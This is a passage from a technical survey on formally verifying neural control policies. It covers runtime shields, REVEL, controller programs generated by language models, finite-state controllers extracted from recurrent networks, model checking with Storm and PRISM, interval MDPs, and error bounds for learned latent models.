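| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
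| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The cart-pole shield overrode about 0.04% of the network's actions. In the platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after being corrected, so preventing one failure could take many interventions. About a quarter of the shield's interventions on the oscillator were unnecessary.

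The shield depends on the model of the machine, so changing the machine requires a new shield. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 0.15 metres, they found a new program and invariant in 239 seconds. Training the large network they used in that test had taken at least 1,500 seconds.

Evaluating the polynomial at every step takes time. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a simpler test. The shield compares the network's action with that of a verified linear program and overrules the network if the two actions differ by more than a threshold λ. On eight benchmarks, this shield had no failed runs, added less than half as much running time as the older shields, and intervened 313 times on average instead of 473.

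But Shi and colleagues choose the threshold λ by simulation, so the proof for the linear program doesn't extend to the shielded network. In the one-variable example, if the network's action can differ from −0.7x by up to λ, the next state is 0.5x plus an error of at most λ. The interval |x| ≤ 1 is still an invariant when λ = 0.5, but when λ = 0.6, a run from 0.5 can reach 0.85 and then 1.025, which is unsafe, although the program on its own is safe. In Shi and colleagues' tests, random thresholds led to an average of 117 failures per 1,000 runs, compared with 79 without a shield. For the tuned thresholds, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

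### REVEL: safety during training

A shield can also prevent accidents while a network is still learning. If the shield never changes, though, it may block actions that would be safe under a better program, and the network cannot learn from them. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore update the shield during training. Their method, REVEL, combines a network f, a program g made of linear formulas for different regions, and an invariant φ for that program:

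if every state that f(s) could lead to is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a network f to imitate the current program g.
2. Improve f with ordinary reinforcement learning while g and φ stay fixed.
3. Fit a new program to the improved policy and find an invariant for it.

The second step needs no verification, because the safety of the combined policy depends only on g and φ. In the third step, REVEL splits a region in two and fits a linear formula to each part. After every small adjustment, it moves the coefficients back into a range that the verifier has already proved safe. No step requires a proof about a neural network, which is important because verifiers of the time could not check any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

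REVEL guarantees that every policy it runs during training, including the last one, is safe in the worst case, not just on average or with high probability. But the guarantee covers the network only while the shield is running. It also requires a safe program to start from and a worst-case model that includes everything the real environment can do. Anderson and colleagues wrote both by hand, with upper and lower bounds in place of functions such as the sine. If the real machine exceeds those bounds, the proof no longer applies.

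Two learning algorithms without REVEL's guarantee, one penalized for safety violations and one constrained, each violated the safety property on eight of ten tasks. On the pendulum, the constrained algorithm averaged 9,906 violations per training run. REVEL also outperformed a fixed shield on four tasks. In a test where a car follows another as closely as possible, the fixed shield made the car brake early, while REVEL learned to close the gap faster and brake later without crashing.

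Updating the shield took between 74% and 97% of the training time on eight of the ten tasks, and almost eight hours in the slowest case.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a control program without copying a neural network. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write and revise Python programs for a simulated mill that rolls a steel slab thinner over several passes. The best program scored 60.9 on 81 test orders, compared with 46.7 for a simple program written by hand.

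For all 174 programs, the solver Z3 proved that no pass makes the slab thinner than its target, exceeds the permitted reduction or uses a negative reduction. The median check took 0.05 seconds. These properties cover only single steps, and they do not rule out two kinds of fault. They restrict a program's actions but not the resulting forces, so the best program could still break the mill's force or torque limits. It did so 13 times in the 81 tests, compared with 4 for the handwritten program.

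The best program also failed to finish 5 of 42 unusual orders. In one, the slab still had to lose 3.400015 mm when the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the program skipped its finishing pass and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the same state repeated until the run ended. None of the 11 properties required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line property would have caught the fault by requiring a pass of at least 1 mm whenever one is needed and permitted.

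An early version of their checking software reported invalid proofs for 63 programs that the reduction changes in the right direction with thickness, because it had substituted a constant for code it could not translate. The corrected version could not prove this property for any of the 174 programs.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, verifies behaviour over whole runs. A language model writes the weights of a small policy network directly, without training. Storm, a program that computes probabilities in finite MDPs, then checks whether the network meets the requirement. The language model uses the result to revise the weights. This produced a verified policy in all six attempts at a complex "until" property. Four of six policies written for two transport jobs also completed three jobs with probability 1. The method needs a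 finite model of the environment, so it does not apply directly to cart-pole.

### Policies with memory

If cart-pole's sensors do not measure speeds, the policy needs to store information from earlier steps to tell whether the pole is rising or falling, and even one bit can help. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) includes a cart-pole program, written by a language model, that takes the previous push as an input, so a verifier has to treat that push as part of the state.

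Recurrent networks have a much larger memory, a list of real numbers called the hidden state, which they update at every step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* verifies networks with memory directly, on the version of cart-pole without speed readings. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) instead distills a recurrent network into a finite-state controller, which has a small number of memory states. The current memory state n and the observation z determine the probability of each action. Together with the chosen action, they also determine the next memory state.

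Carr and colleagues obtain the memory states by inserting a narrow layer that compresses the network's hidden state to B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This groups the infinitely many hidden states into at most 3^B memory states, or 27 if B = 3. They then run the modified network and record which memory state follows each combination of memory state, action and observation.

The last step combines the controller with a finite model of the environment. Each state of the combined system pairs an environment state with a memory state, so 1,000 environment states and 9 memory states give at most 9,000 pairs. The controller fixes the probability of every action and the model fixes the probability of every result, so Storm can compute the probability of reaching a goal by solving a system of linear equations.

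A controller with too few memory states cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. In an example from Carr and colleagues, each run starts at random in one of three states that look the same. With one memory state, a controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 1/3. With two, it can alternate between up and down, which raises the probability to the required 0.9 or more.

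A failed check can also mean that the recurrent network itself is poor. To tell the two apart, Carr and colleagues look at the controller's action probabilities in the states where the property fails. If the controller chooses almost at random there, the network needs more training. If it clearly prefers one action, they allow more memory states. (One passage in the paper reverses this rule, but the worked example follows it.)

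The largest test had about 160,000 environment states. After 2.3 hours of computation, a controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. On a smaller version, verification took only 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took 206. Carr and colleagues put the loss in performance at no more than 2% of the optimum, but on two of their problems the controller's expected cost was 9% and 10% above that of the best conventional solver.

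*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the number of memory states in such methods grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. In this case the limit of 3^B depends on B, the width of the narrow layer, and the controllers used at most 16 memory states. The objection still applies to tasks that require a wide layer, because each number added to the layer triples the limit. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers two other ways to extract a controller. One applies Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm, to recorded observations and actions. The other trains a recurrent network with a specially encoded hidden state.

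### How they compare with trees

Programs can have far fewer cases than trees have leaves, but each case can be long. A polynomial of degree 4 in cart-pole's four variables has up to 70 coefficients, so the four conditions in the cart-pole program can contain 280 coefficients, compared with two thresholds in the five-node tree. With the oscillator's 18 variables, one condition can have 7,315 coefficients. A finite-state controller has few memory states, but its table needs an entry for each combination of memory state and observation. For memory updates, it needs an entry for each combination of memory state, observation and action.

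A simple policy loses more performance when it runs alone than when it serves as a shield for the network. Without the network, the cart-pole program took 2.8 times as many steps to settle as the shielded network, and the self-driving program took 3.5 times as many. The difference is sometimes small. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the networks settled in 13.3 steps on average, the shielded networks in 23.6 and the linear programs alone in 25.1. A tree could also serve as a shield if it came with an invariant.

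The three forms also suit different properties. Trees are convenient for checking robustness, and for checking safety over a fixed number of steps. A program's invariant proves safety for unlimited time, but not that the system ever reaches a goal. For example, a cart-pole program could satisfy its invariant forever without bringing the cart back to the middle. Storm can compute the probability that a finite-state controller satisfies "reach" and "avoid until" properties, and can compute its expected costs, but only if the environment has finitely many states.

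## Computing failure probabilities when the dynamics are known

Storm needs a finite model, and cart-pole has infinitely many states. But if the equations of motion are known, a verifier can build a finite model whose worst-case failure probability is at least as high as the real system's. The method for solving this model is the same as for any other finite model.

### The equations and a three-state example

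Once a policy is fixed in a finite MDP, each state s leads to each state s′ with a fixed probability P(s, s′). Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching a failure state from s. Then:

p(s) = 1 if s is a failure state

p(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a failure state

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′) otherwise

Without the second line, a safe state that only leads back to itself would give the equation p(s) = p(s), which any number satisfies. If the actions are not fixed, the third line takes the maximum over actions, which gives the failure probability under the worst possible policy.

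Take a very crude model of balancing in which the pole is upright, leaning or fallen. An upright pole stays upright with probability 0.99 and starts to lean with probability 0.01. From a lean, the policy recovers with probability 0.9 and the pole falls with probability 0.1. Writing u and l for the failure probabilities from upright and leaning, the equations are

u = 0.99 u + 0.01 l

l = 0.9 u + 0.1

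The first equation gives u = l, and the second then gives u = l = 1. The pole is certain to fall eventually, because the chance of a fall never goes away. A more useful question is how likely it is to fall within k steps. For k = 0 both probabilities are 0, and after that

uₖ = 0.99 uₖ₋₁ + 0.01 lₖ₋₁

lₖ = 0.9 uₖ₋₁ + 0.1

| Steps k | From upright | From leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
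| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |
| 200 | 0.179 | 0.260 |

This repeated updating is value iteration. For a horizon of k steps, it takes exactly k rounds. Without a horizon, the values rise towards the solution of the original equations, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### What discounting hides

Discounted reachability gives a failure at step t the weight γᵗ:

v(s) = Σ γᵗ Pr(first failure at step t, starting from s)

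The equations are the same as before, except that the right-hand side of the third line is multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.99, the three-state example gives a discounted value of v = 0.088 from upright. The same policy has a failure probability of 0.179 over 200 steps and 1 over unlimited time.

The discounted value is also a probability, but it is the probability of failure in a run that has a 1% chance of being cut off before each step. Such runs last about 100 steps on average, or two seconds of cart-pole, so later failures add little to the value. A policy that fails at the first step in 20% of runs and never fails otherwise has a value of 0.198, so it looks worse than a policy that always fails at step 200, which has a value of 0.134.

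A discounted value can still give a bound for a fixed horizon, because every failure within k steps has a weight of at least γᵏ:

Pr(failure within k steps) ≤ v / γᵏ

For 200 steps and γ = 0.99, this means dividing the discounted value by 0.134, so proving a failure probability of at most 1% requires a discounted value of at most 0.00134. With γ = 0.999, the discounted value must be at most 0.0082.

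With discounting, each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the convergence proof for Q-learning. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that this no longer holds without discounting. Value iteration can then take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, and a small change between rounds does not mean that the error is small.

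### Model checkers and the stopping problem

The standard tools for these calculations are PRISM and Storm. The user describes the model in a modelling language or in Python, and the tool lists all reachable states and solves the equations. *A storm is Coming* (2017) reports that Storm, then new, solved 361 of 380 test tasks, while PRISM solved 346. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the current version on a children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the states in this game.

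For years, model checkers stopped value iteration when a round changed every value by less than a chosen tolerance. In the three-state example, a tolerance of 0.001 would end the calculation after three rounds with a failure probability of 0.00199, although the true value is 1. A tolerance of 0.000001 would end it after about 7,000 rounds with a probability of 0.999, an error a thousand times the tolerance. Current tools would avoid this particular mistake because they first find states with probability 0 or 1 by checking which states can reach which others.

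That check does not help when the answer lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a five-state example with a true probability of 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. The computed values approach the true probability from below, so for a failure probability, this kind of error makes the system look safer than it is.

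Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second list of values. The first list starts at 0 and rises, the second starts at 1 and falls, and the true probabilities always lie between them, so the answer is known to be accurate once the gap is small enough. The tool first has to merge groups of states in which a run could stay forever, or the upper values may never come down. In the same five-state example, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's own method computes its bounds from the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps, and was about 20% faster on average over a large set of benchmarks.

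In theory, linear programming finds the exact solution in polynomial time. But Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of models, with size n, for which the correct minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Every solver they tried with ordinary floating-point numbers failed once n was large enough. The widely used commercial solver Gurobi was correct up to n = 18 and then returned about 1/2 for both probabilities. Simple value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500 at n = 20. Computing with exact fractions gave the right answers but took longer.

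### Rounding errors and certified answers

Even interval iteration can give a wrong verdict if rounding errors are not controlled. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) used a model whose failure probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸ and asked whether it is at most 1/2. Standard 64-bit numbers cannot distinguish the two values, and Storm wrongly reported that the property held, even with an algorithm advertised as sound. An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ has no practical importance, but rounding happens in every iteration and the errors can build up. Rounding the lower values down and the upper values up each time keeps the true probability between them.

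Two projects in 2025 went further and had a computer check that the results were correct. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved an implementation correct down to low-level code, including its rounding. They ran it on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, and every calculation finished within ten minutes. The verified code was as fast as unverified versions. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the two bounds. It doesn't guarantee that the bounds get close to each other, although they did in all 49 cases, and it doesn't cover the software that reads and prepares the model.

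Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, instead check each answer after an ordinary program has produced it. For an upper bound on the failure probability, the certificate is a list of values x(s) such that one more update raises none of them:

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, s′) x(s′) for every state s that is not a failure state

with x(s) = 1 for failure states. Any list that passes this test is an upper bound everywhere, however the program found it. Lower bounds need some extra information to show that runs actually get to the target. The modified version of Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states but ran out of time above ten million, with a limit of 15 minutes. For a safety argument that depends on one number, this seems well worth the extra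 computing time.

### From boxes to an interval MDP

A continuous system becomes finite when a verifier divides its state space into boxes and treats each box as one state. The states in a box behave similarly but not identically, so the model needs ranges instead of exact probabilities. The verifier builds it in three steps:

1. Divide the relevant part of the state space into boxes, and label a box *fail* if it contains any failure state.
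2. For each box, find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the policy chooses each action, valid for every state in the box. Bound propagation through the network can provide these.
3. For each box and action, use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state, and record which boxes it touches.

The result is an interval MDP. Suppose that everywhere in one box of cart-pole states, the policy pushes right with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Pushing right leads to a box with a failure probability of 0.01, and pushing left to one with 0.2. Then the failure probability from this box lies between

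0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067

With more than two possible next boxes, we can still find the worst case easily by giving each one the lowest probability its interval allows, then giving the remaining probability to the most dangerous boxes until they reach their upper limits. Robust value iteration does this for every box in every round. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), both PRISM and Storm can do it.

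The worst-case failure probability computed from the interval MDP is an upper bound on the real one over any number of steps. A real state's action probabilities lie within the intervals for its box, and its next state lies in one of the recorded boxes. The worst case over all permitted probabilities and boxes is therefore at least as bad as what really happens in one step, and the same reasoning applies to each further step.

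Even narrow intervals can lead to a wide range of results. If the probability of failure at each step is only known to lie between 0.01 and 0.03, the probability over ten steps lies between

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%

If the failure probability must be at most 20%, we can't tell from this model whether the policy meets the requirement. The board game analysed by Volk and colleagues shows the same effect. If the probability of each face of the die can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of 1/6, the best winning probability can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80 instead of 0.631.

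### Bacci and Parker's method for random policies

Bacci and Parker's 2020 cart-pole study covered policies that always choose the same action in the same state, where the randomness came from faulty hardware. Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) used interval MDPs to extend the approach to these policies. The dynamics in the 2022 study are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

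The method uses abstract interpretation, which means calculating with whole sets of states. The verifier works forward from the allowed initial states, creating only the sets the policy might reach. It can represent these sets as boxes, octagons (which also limit sums and differences of two variables), or more general shapes with sides in chosen directions.

For each set, the verifier has to bound the action probabilities. The network computes a score zᵢ for each action i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

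pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A mixed-integer solver finds the lowest and highest value of each score over the set. An action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If the score for right lies between 1 and 2 and the score for left between 0 and 0.5, the bounds for right are

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0.5)) = 0.62

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88

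These bounds are safe but may be loose, because the two extreme scores may never occur in the same state. (The formula printed in the paper replaces the lowest score x of a competing action by 1 − x. In this example that would give an upper bound of 0.73, which could be too low. It is presumably a misprint, but matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper.)

If the bounds for any action differ by more than a limit φ, the verifier splits the set. It first samples 1,000 states and runs the network on them. If the network's outputs for an action already differ by more than φ, the verifier can split without calling the solver, which saves time. To choose the cut, it tries each direction in which the shape has a side and looks for the position that best separates states with a high probability of the action from states with a low one. It avoids cutting off very thin slices, which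 would create many sets and make little progress.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three systems, with networks of two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units:

- In *bouncing ball*, a paddle has to hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing.
- In *cruise control*, a car must not run into the car ahead, which drives at a constant 28 m/s.
- In *pendulum*, the policy must keep a pole close enough to upright to be able to recover.

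These are some of the results. "Reuse" means that the verifier does not explore a new set that lies inside an earlier one, but uses the earlier one in its place:

| System | Steps | Shape | φ | Reuse | States in interval MDP | Bound on failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starts | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | yes | 411 | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
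| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

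Bounds for the same kind of policy in the same environment can differ enormously. For the ball with many starts, the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from over-approximation, since the analysis using octagons proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. A high bound therefore isn't evidence that a policy is dangerous. The lower end of the computed range also doesn't prove a minimum failure probability, because a set counts as failed if even one state in it is a failure.

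More flexible shapes can give worse bounds. On cruise control, the general shapes gave a bound of 0.47 with φ = 0.33 and reuse, compared with 0.084 for boxes and 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the general shapes grouped together large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe region.

The horizons are also short, typically the longest that the verifier could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model rather than solving it. In cruise control, the permitted starts include a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 m/s, which is 4 m/s faster than the car ahead. The policy can brake at only 1 m/s², so a car that starts with both will crash after 0.84 seconds whatever the policy does. The bound of 0.031 can only be correct because the seven steps end before then, so it provides very little evidence about whether the policy drives safely.

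### Why the number of boxes explodes

All three systems are small, and the ball and the pendulum have only two state variables. With ten intervals per variable, a grid for eight variables has 100 million boxes, the size of the largest models that Kohlen and colleagues solved. The number of transitions grows even faster. If the set of next states overlaps two intervals in each of n variables, it overlaps 2ⁿ boxes. With eight variables, that is 256 next boxes for every box and action, or 25.6 billion probability intervals per action. At 16 bytes each, these intervals take up about 410 gigabytes.

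Recent work mainly reduces this second number. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes the memory needed for transitions as a practical limit on how fine a model can be, and splits the transition function by variable. This works well if random disturbances affect each variable independently. For each box and action, the model then stores 16 intervals, two for each of the eight variables, instead of 256, which reduces the 410 gigabytes to about 26.

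Splitting the transitions by variable can also give tighter bounds. Suppose that two variables each go up with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, independently of each other, and that the system fails if both go up or both go down. An ordinary interval MDP stores a separate interval for each of the four combinations, which runs from 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the worst case it gives the two safe combinations 0.16 each, which leaves a failure probability of 0.68. But no pair of independent variables can produce those numbers. The true worst case is

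0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) already pointed out that the standard construction ignores this kind of structure. Using it makes the worst case harder to compute, because the calculation involves products of unknown probabilities. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) encloses the possible products in linear constraints, which are slightly too loose but quick to solve.

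*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) adds bounds on the probability of reaching groups of boxes, which may overlap. The extra bounds tighten the results but take more memory and time. The paper also introduces a second type of model, the SMDP. Compared with an ordinary interval MDP on the same boxes, an SMDP gives bounds that are at least as tight and takes about as long to solve. In the paper's experiments, the bounds from SMDPs loosened less as the number of variables grew.

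These methods reduce the computation for each box or make its result more accurate, but the number of boxes in a uniform grid still grows tenfold with each added variable. They also deal with designing controllers for systems with random disturbances. For a trained network, the verifier must still bound the action probabilities in every box, which took much of the time in Bacci and Parker's experiments. For now, the approach suits systems with a few variables and requirements over short time horizons. The longest horizon in Bacci and Parker's 2022 experiments was 20 steps, a tenth of what the cart-pole property requires.

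## What a learned finite model must satisfy when the dynamics are unknown

Building an interval MDP requires the equations of motion, but for many machines engineers have only a simulator or recorded runs. They can still learn a finite model from such data and use Storm to compute failure probabilities in it. Those probabilities are useful only if the model behaves much like the real machine. Delgrange and colleagues showed how to bound the difference using the model's average error in predicting a single step, which engineers can estimate by running the policy.

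### One policy in two environments

The learned finite model is called a latent model, and its states are called latent states. It has its own transition probabilities P̄, rewards R̄ and labels, where the bar marks parts of the model. Two functions connect it to the real environment. The state embedding function φ maps every real state s to a latent state φ(s). The action embedding function ψ maps a latent action ā in state s to a real action ψ(s, ā). For cart-pole, the latent actions can be the two pushes. For a car, a latent action might mean "brake", and ψ would map it to the exact force for the current speed.

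The distilled policy π̄ chooses a latent action for each latent state, so it can run in both environments:

real environment: s → φ(s) → ā → ψ(s, ā) → s′

latent model: s̄ → ā → s̄′

Suppose φ maps a cart-pole state with the pole leaning 3° to latent state 217, where the policy chooses "right". In the real environment, the cart is pushed right, the physics determines the next real state, and φ maps that state to a latent state. In the latent model, the next latent state is drawn at random directly from P̄(· | 217, right). The policy is the same in both cases, so any difference in behaviour comes from the model. The original network is not used in either case, and Delgrange and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold only for the distilled policy.

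The framework goes back to *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which trained latent models to predict rewards and next latent states, mainly to give learning algorithms a compact description of complicated inputs such as screen images. Its latent states were lists of real numbers. Delgrange and colleagues adapted the theory to finite latent models, which a model checker needs, and added labels, continuous actions, and a way to estimate the errors when the environment is random.

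### Bisimulation and its distance version

Ideally, every real state would be bisimilar to its latent state. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and reward and if, under every action, both have the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Bisimilar states have the same value for every property that depends on labels and rewards, so Storm's result for the model would hold exactly for the real system.

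Exact bisimilarity is too much to ask of a learned model. Suppose that the pole falls in the next step with probability 0.10 from one state and 0.12 from another, and is otherwise safe forever. These two states are not bisimilar, and they still would not be if the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.1000001. The bisimulation distance measures how far two states are from being bisimilar under a given policy:

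d(s₁, s₂) = 1 if the labels differ

d(s₁, s₂) = γ × W(next states of s₁, next states of s₂) otherwise

W is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and moving an amount p from state s to state t adds p × d(s, t) to the total. W is the smallest possible total. In the example, 0.02 has to move from "safe" to "fallen". These states have different labels, so the distance between them is 1, and with γ = 0.99 the distance between the two original states is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. Their discounted failure probabilities, 0.099 and 0.1188, also differ by 0.0198.

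The definition uses d on both sides, but it has exactly one solution because the factor γ shrinks errors, as in the Bellman equation. The distance is zero only for bisimilar states, and it bounds the difference in discounted reachability and in a family of other discounted properties. A version for returns adds (1 − γ) times the difference in rewards. Delgrange and colleagues note that these distances are intractable to compute in practice, especially in continuous spaces, so they use one-step errors to bound the average distance.

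### Reward loss and transition loss

The reward loss L_R is the average error in predicting the reward, and the transition loss L_P is the average error in predicting the next latent state:

L_R = average of | R(s, ā) − R̄(φ(s), ā) |

L_P = average of TV( φP(· | s, ā), P̄(· | φ(s), ā) )

φP is the distribution we get by taking one step in the real environment and applying φ to the result. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between two distributions. For example:

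| Next latent state | Real environment | Latent model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Leaning | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fallen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

TV = ½ × (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.01) = 0.06

This means the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most 0.06. If the distance between any two different latent states is 1, total variation equals the Wasserstein distance.

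Both averages are over the stationary distribution of the distilled policy in the real environment, which makes them local losses. Gelada and colleagues also define global losses, which are the largest errors over all states and actions. Small global losses would give a guarantee for every state, much like an interval MDP. But they consider global losses infeasible to measure in large tasks, and data from many regions of the state space is often unavailable.

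### From one-step errors to the value gap

Let v(s) be the discounted probability of reaching *fail* from the real state s, and v̄(φ(s)) the value that Storm computes for its latent state. We want to bound the gap between them:

g(s) = | v(s) − v̄(φ(s)) |

If s is a failure state, so is φ(s), because the two have the same label. Both values are then 1 and the gap is 0. In every other state, each value is γ times the average value one step later:

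v(s) = γ E[ v(s′) ]

v̄(φ(s)) = γ Ē[ v̄(s̄′) ]

E averages over the real next state and Ē over the model's prediction. Now add and subtract γ E[ v̄(φ(s′)) ], which uses the model's values but the real next state:

g(s) ≤ γ E[ g(s′) ] + γ | E[ v̄(φ(s′)) ] − Ē[ v̄(s̄′) ] |

The last term compares two averages of the same function v̄ under different distributions. Since v̄ always lies between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most the total variation distance, written TV(s) here:

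g(s) ≤ γ E[ g(s′) ] + γ TV(s)

The final step is to average over the stationary distribution. If s has this distribution, so does the next state s′, so g(s) and g(s′) have the same average, G. The average of TV(s) is L_P, and therefore

G ≤ γ G + γ L_P

G ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

The bound γL_P / (1 − γ) equals the sum γL_P + γ²L_P + γ³L_P + …, in which each step adds a new error and later errors count for less. The same argument works for "avoid until" properties, because states that violate the property have value 0 in both environments. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this quantity also bounds the average label-based bisimulation distance between real states and their latent states.

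With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the transition loss by 99. A loss of 0.0001 limits the average gap to about 0.01, while a loss of 0.0101 or more makes the bound vacuous. Delgrange and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 or more in most of their tests. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces the multiplier to 9, but an event 50 steps away then has a weight of only 0.005.

For small losses, the bound is close to the best possible. Suppose the pole falls with probability 0.001 at every step, but this probability is 0 in the model. The discounted failure probability is then 0.090 in the true system and 0 in the model, and the bound on the gap is 0.099.

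Limiting the failure probability over a fixed number of steps requires an even smaller loss. For a bound of 1% over 200 steps, the discounted value must be at most 0.00134. Even if Storm finds no possible failure in the model, the transition loss must therefore be at most 0.0000135, and the resulting guarantee covers only the average over the stationary distribution.

### The bound for returns

For returns, each step adds an error in the reward as well as one in the transition:

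average gap in return ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

K is the largest difference in return between two latent states, or an upper bound on it. It replaces the 1 in the earlier argument, where values lay between 0 and 1. Delgrange and colleagues scale rewards to between −½ and ½, so with γ = 0.99, returns lie between −50 and 50 and K is at most 100. K can be much smaller if the latent states have similar rewards and often lead to the same next states.

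Their formula also allows K = 50, the largest absolute return, but this is too small by a factor of two. For example, if the real system always earns ½ per step, and the model has a 0.0001 probability per step of moving to a state that earns −½ forever, the real return is 50 and the model's is 49.02, a gap of 0.98. With K = 50 the formula gives a bound of only 0.495, while K = 100 gives 0.99.

Gelada and colleagues had to assume that nearby latent states don't lead to very different futures, which they call a relatively strong assumption. A finite latent model meets it automatically, since the total variation distance between two distributions is at most 1.

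### States that share a latent state

All real states with the same latent state get the same action probabilities and the same computed value, so they should have similar true values. Delgrange and colleagues give this bound for two such states:

| v(s₁) − v(s₂) | ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ) × ( 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂) )

where ξ(s) is the probability of state s in the stationary distribution. The reasoning is that a state with a 1% share of the time contributes 1% of its gap to the average, so its own gap can be at most 100 times the average.

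In a continuous environment, however, a single state usually has probability 0, so the bound divides by zero. Interpreting ξ as a density doesn't help, because the gap at a single point can be large without affecting the average. A follow-up, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), restates the bound with the same division. Global losses would avoid the problem, because Gelada and colleagues' version of the bound for returns limits the difference to twice the worst-case gap, without dividing by a probability.

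In continuous spaces, we can still bound the average gap within a region. If the policy spends 1% of its time in a region and L_P = 0.0001, the average gap there is at most 0.0099 / 0.01 = 0.99, so the bound is almost vacuous.

### The bound for the start of an episode

Users usually want to know the failure probability from the start of an episode. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, obtain a bound for this by adding a reset state between episodes. The policy visits this state once per episode, so if an episode lasts N steps on average, the reset state has probability 1/N. This single state has a positive probability even in a continuous environment, so dividing by it is legitimate:

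gap at the start ≤ N L_P / (1 − γ)

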